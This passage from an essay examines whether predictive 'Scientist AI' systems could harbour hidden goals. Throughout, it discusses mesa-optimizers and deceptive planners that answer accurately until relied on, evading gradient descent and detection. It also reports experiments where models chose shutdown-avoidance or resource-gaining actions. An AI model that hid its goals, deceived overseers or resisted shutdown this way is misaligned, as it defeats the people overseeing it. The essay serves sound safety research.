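| The 100 hardest | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| The 60 hardest | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10¹² |
| The 40 hardest | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

This calculation includes no signal about consequences, yet the enrichment exceeds 10¹² when the errors fall only on the 60 hardest questions. Questions about disasters that have never happened are likely to be among the hardest. Giving safety questions a minimum share of the training objective doesn't add evidence that is missing from the records.

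Some of this effect might already be present at initialization in a real network. If large predictors resemble the small networks that closely matched a Bayesian sample on handwritten digits, C_bad will be small. But random networks with the same low loss would then tend to make the same errors on the hard questions, so R_shell would be larger.

### Does accurate prediction favor goal-directed computation?

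In the argument so far, low loss could be linked to danger only by coincidence, through which questions happen to be hard. Some critics think the link is more direct, because running something like an agent may be the best way to predict a complicated world. If so, goal-directed predictors would be common among accurate ones, and either R_shell or C_bad would be large.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the usual terms for this concern. Training searches possible weights for ones that give a low loss. The network it finds may also run a search, for instance through possible plans, and score them by its own objective. The paper calls training the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer. The base optimizer's safety properties may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer, so training that isn't directed at consequences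 could still produce a goal-directed network.

Critics give three reasons why training on prediction might favor such networks. The most persuasive is that a general search can replace a long list of answers. Suppose a predictor has to forecast the route a taxi driver will take between any two of 1,000 junctions. Storing a route for each of the 999,000 possible trips would take far more space than storing the map and a procedure for finding the quickest route. Limited capacity, or a bias toward short descriptions, would therefore favor the procedure.

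Gradient descent can find procedures of this kind. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that searches a network of connected points by looking 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. The paper proves that training can reach this solution if the data contain suitable worked examples.

In the taxi example, however, the search serves the driver's goal. The predictor finds the quickest route because the driver wants it, and would forecast a scenic route for a driver who preferred one. The network would become dangerous only if it used the search to choose its own answers for their effects. Critics think this could take only a small change, since a network that can model deceptive people already has the ability to work out how to deceive.

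A second argument starts from limited computing power. A network can't consider everything relevant to a question, so it must choose which parts of the input to examine and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Training improves these choices because better ones lower the loss. Critics argue that a system with many such habits will apply them to any new way to improve its predictions, including taking over more computers or making the world easier to predict.

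The third argument is that science needs experiments. If people who drink coffee live longer, the coffee may be the cause, or healthy people may drink more of it. Records of who drank coffee can't show which is true without further assumptions, but an experiment could. A predictor that never acts might therefore learn less about causes than an agent would.

The predictor's inability to run experiments is a better objection to its usefulness than to its safety, because that inability doesn't give it a goal. The records include the results of experiments that people have already done, and where the records leave the cause uncertain, the posterior can divide its probability between the explanations. However, developers then have a reason to let the predictor run experiments and to train it on the results. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training on such feedback would bring back the pressure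 they are trying to exclude.

Supporters of the proposal reply that agency is a matter of degree and depends on the training signal. A competent system trained to raise a company's share price over several years will almost certainly become an agent. A system scored on each answer against fixed data is much less likely to become one. Critics accept that scoring answers this way lowers the risk, but they argue that if it takes more computing power to reach a given ability, the extra computing power might itself make an inner optimizer more likely. Nobody has measured the net effect on risk.

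### Would gradient descent remove a hidden planner?

Suppose an inner optimizer appears and has a goal other than giving accurate answers. Whenever it gives a worse answer to further that goal, the loss rises and gradient descent weakens the part of the network responsible. Reporting a 30% risk as 1.5% raises the expected log loss by 0.66 nats. If the network did this on one training question in 1,000, the total increase over a billion questions would be about 660,000 nats. This assumes the records contain enough evidence for the error to raise the loss.

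A planner that understood its situation could avoid this disadvantage by answering accurately until people started relying on it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) distinguishes the risk that a supposed predictor is really a deceptive agent from the risk that a real predictor produces unsafe output. Users can reduce the second risk by choosing their questions carefully, but this gives little protection against a deceptive agent. In *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, a chapter of the same work, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues therefore treat the idea that language models are predictors as an assumption and ask how likely it is to be true.

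Skeptics reply that the same reasoning applies to a network that answers perfectly during training and then produces random digits. That network would also have a low training loss, but few people expect training to produce it. Low training loss alone therefore doesn't explain why a network would acquire this particular hidden behavior. Skeptics also argue that a planner would have to develop gradually. Early versions would sometimes mistake training for real use and reveal themselves, so gradient descent could remove them before they became skilled at hiding.

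That is a strong objection to the idea that training would produce a fully formed schemer, but it is weaker if the planning first develops because it improves predictions. A search that helps predict taxi routes lowers the loss at every stage, so gradient descent would not tend to weaken it. The goal could remain accuracy throughout training and lead to different behavior only when new options became available.

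Statelessness makes hiding harder, because the predictor can recognize real use only from the question itself. Developers can train it on any question they can think of, but not on questions about real events that happen after training ends. A reference to such an event could let the predictor recognize real use.

### Planning how to think

The argument from limited computing power raises the question of whether choosing what to think about amounts to steering the world. This choice is goal-directed in the sense that the network favors some computations because they lead to better estimates. The network may reach a good estimate from many starting points and despite missing or misleading information, which is robust goal achievement on a small scale.

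Steering the world requires more than planning how to reason. Someone working out the thousandth digit of pi can choose among methods and drop one that looks slow, but nothing she does will change the digit. The posterior is just as fixed, so a predictor that plans its reasoning in order to approximate it can't improve its score by changing the weather or the behavior of depositors. It could improve its score that way if its target were what actually happens after it answers.

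This supports the choice of a fixed target, but a predictor that wanted to be close to the posterior could still want faster computers. Someone who cared only about digits of pi would want them too, and might do harm to get them. During training, the network has a fixed amount of computing power and can't gain more by influencing people, so training never rewards it for trying. It is an open question whether the network learns to use this computing power well or to get good estimates by any means, and both rules would give the same training loss.

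Tool use also blurs the line between thinking and acting. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will close next month, and the predictor asks the city's engineers for their latest report. The request may prompt an inspection that leads the city to close the bridge. Bengio and colleagues allow a tool only if it reduces the error on the current question, the predictor conditions on its result as information, and its use doesn't train the predictor to steer events. For any learned part that chooses tools, success should mean a lower loss, not a particular effect on the world.

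Their design already contains a learned part, the Explainer, that chooses what to think about by proposing intermediate statements for the predictor to evaluate. By including it, they partly concede the critics' point about limited computing power. One advantage of the Explainer is that people can read its statements, unlike a search hidden in the weights.

For tasks that require action, LawZero proposes putting the agency in separate code that people can audit. The code might look up a document, run a simulation or plan an experiment, and the safety filter would check the results. Bengio told Wiblin that one could even build an agent this way. The code would choose an action based on how likely each option is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and people could read those goals in the code.

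This is a good answer to the claim that a useful system needs goals in its weights. It doesn't show that the weights contain no goals, because an audit of the outer code can't reveal a search inside the network. The outer code can also make the network's errors more dangerous. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and the code tests 10,000 harmful plans while looking for an effective one, the predictor will approve about ten of them. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

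### Experiments on models trained to predict

Researchers have begun to look for goals and plans in networks that learned by prediction. One of the clearest tests is in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf et al., 2025). The researchers recorded agents that had to visit colored places in a certain order while avoiding walls. Some agents moved on a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots. The researchers trained networks from scratch on these recordings to predict each agent's next action and observation. The recordings contained no rewards or descriptions of the goals.

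In the grid version, a linear classifier could identify the agent's current subgoal from the activity inside a six-layer network, and the classifier's confidence grew as the agent moved. The network had therefore learned to infer goals, as one would expect of a good predictor. The researchers then froze the network and, for each subgoal, added a small linear controller that altered the activity halfway through the network. They trained the controllers on further recordings labeled with the subgoals. When they switched the controllers on in the right order, the network solved new tasks with a high success rate, including tasks that were longer than any in its training and combined subgoals in new ways.

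The network had shown no goal of its own before the researchers added the controllers. But the experiment suggests that making a predictor of goals pursue them may take few extra bits. If so, weighting predictors by simplicity would make goal-directed ones less rare. The conversion was easy partly because the network's outputs were already actions. A predictor that returned flood probabilities would also need to model how people would react to each one.

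Language models show a more limited kind of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It counted a model as planning if the model internally represented a future word and that representation caused both the word and a suitable lead-up to it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" would first write "an" rather than "a". Larger models planned more. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often chose the rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

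*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) concludes that the later training that turns a language model into an assistant refines such planning but does not create it. The paper compared the original and further-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on programming tasks. Both versions planned on some tasks and improvised on others, with no clear pattern, and the model sometimes planned toward a wrong answer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that whether a distinct place for the plan forms inside a network depends on the model's size and type.

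These plans concern the text the model is about to produce. Planning a rhyme lets the model write a better couplet, but it isn't evidence that the model has a preference about what happens after someone reads the couplet. The experiments therefore support the claim that prediction can lead to internal planning, but they don't show that it leads to goals about the world.

A model can also pursue a goal without storing it in its weights. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave language models multi-part programming tasks. They found that the outputs of a few components represented the next subgoal. When they copied this representation into a task in another programming language, the model performed the same operation with different code. Their evidence suggests that the model often rereads its instructions, compares them with the work done so far, and does what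 is left.

A model with no memory can still pursue a long task if its context records both the goal and the progress so far, which weakens the protection that statelessness offers. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the context given to the safety filter may include a history of earlier questions, which could serve as that record.

The largest relevant experiment concerns the aims that models pick up from text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only what the training text contained about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AIs behaved either badly or well. The researchers then told each model it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action usually offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown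 or gaining resources.

| Training text | Bad action, scenarios related to the synthetic documents | Bad action, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

These models had learned only by predicting fixed data, with no reward for the effects of their answers, so removing such rewards is not enough to keep power-seeking choices out of a model's output. But the figures are weak evidence of a goal. A model that guessed at random would choose the bad action half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% could reflect little preference. The questions also measured how the model expected an AI assistant to behave, and the fall to 9% shows that this expectation depends strongly on the text.

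Tice and colleagues did not test LawZero's separation of claims from facts, which is meant to prevent this kind of imitation. But their results would be relevant if a developer started from an existing language model to avoid the expense of training a large predictor from random weights. Applying the theorem would then require measuring R_shell in a distribution that already contained whatever aims the model had learned to imitate. Bengio and colleagues specify that their predictor does not start from a language model, although they think experiments that do so could provide useful evidence.

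### Looking for dangerous predictors

The 2026 paper proposes a search that could refute its claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers would train many networks independently from random initializations, sort them into narrow loss bands, and then search each band.

To estimate what share of predictors are dangerous, researchers would have to sample predictors in proportion to their probability at initialization. If they deliberately trained networks to be dangerous, they could find as many as they liked without showing that the share was large. In the band with 20 errors out of 1,000, for example, about 2 × 10²³ predictors make all ten harmful errors, but they make up only 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the band.

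Because direct sampling fails at low loss, Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics or stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The latter adds random noise to each training step so that a long enough run visits different weight settings in known proportions. A real run might stay in one region so long that the proportions would be badly wrong. They also suggest that adding noise to ordinary training might reduce enrichment, but its effect on C_bad is unknown.

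Researchers could test only finished networks to estimate the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, which is what ultimately matters, without estimating R_shell and C_bad separately. But if 1,000 independent runs produced none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance was below about 0.3%. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million runs without a dangerous predictor. Each of the models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. Three million such runs would take 60 billion hours, or nearly seven million years, on one processor.

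To look for enrichment, Bengio and colleagues propose comparing networks with similar loss. Researchers could test whether gradients, remaining errors or other features of training predict which of these networks belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. They need a stand-in because the paper defines danger by the exact posterior, which researchers can't compute. If the predictions were accurate, that would be a warning that training could favor the dangerous set.

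In a small artificial world, like the boxes of biased coins, researchers could calculate the posterior and measure danger directly. They could make some forecasts affect later events, place a filter around the network, and compare many trained networks with random ones that have the same loss. If dangerous networks were common even there, the case for a small bound would be much weaker. If they were rare, they might still be common among networks large enough to model people and plan.
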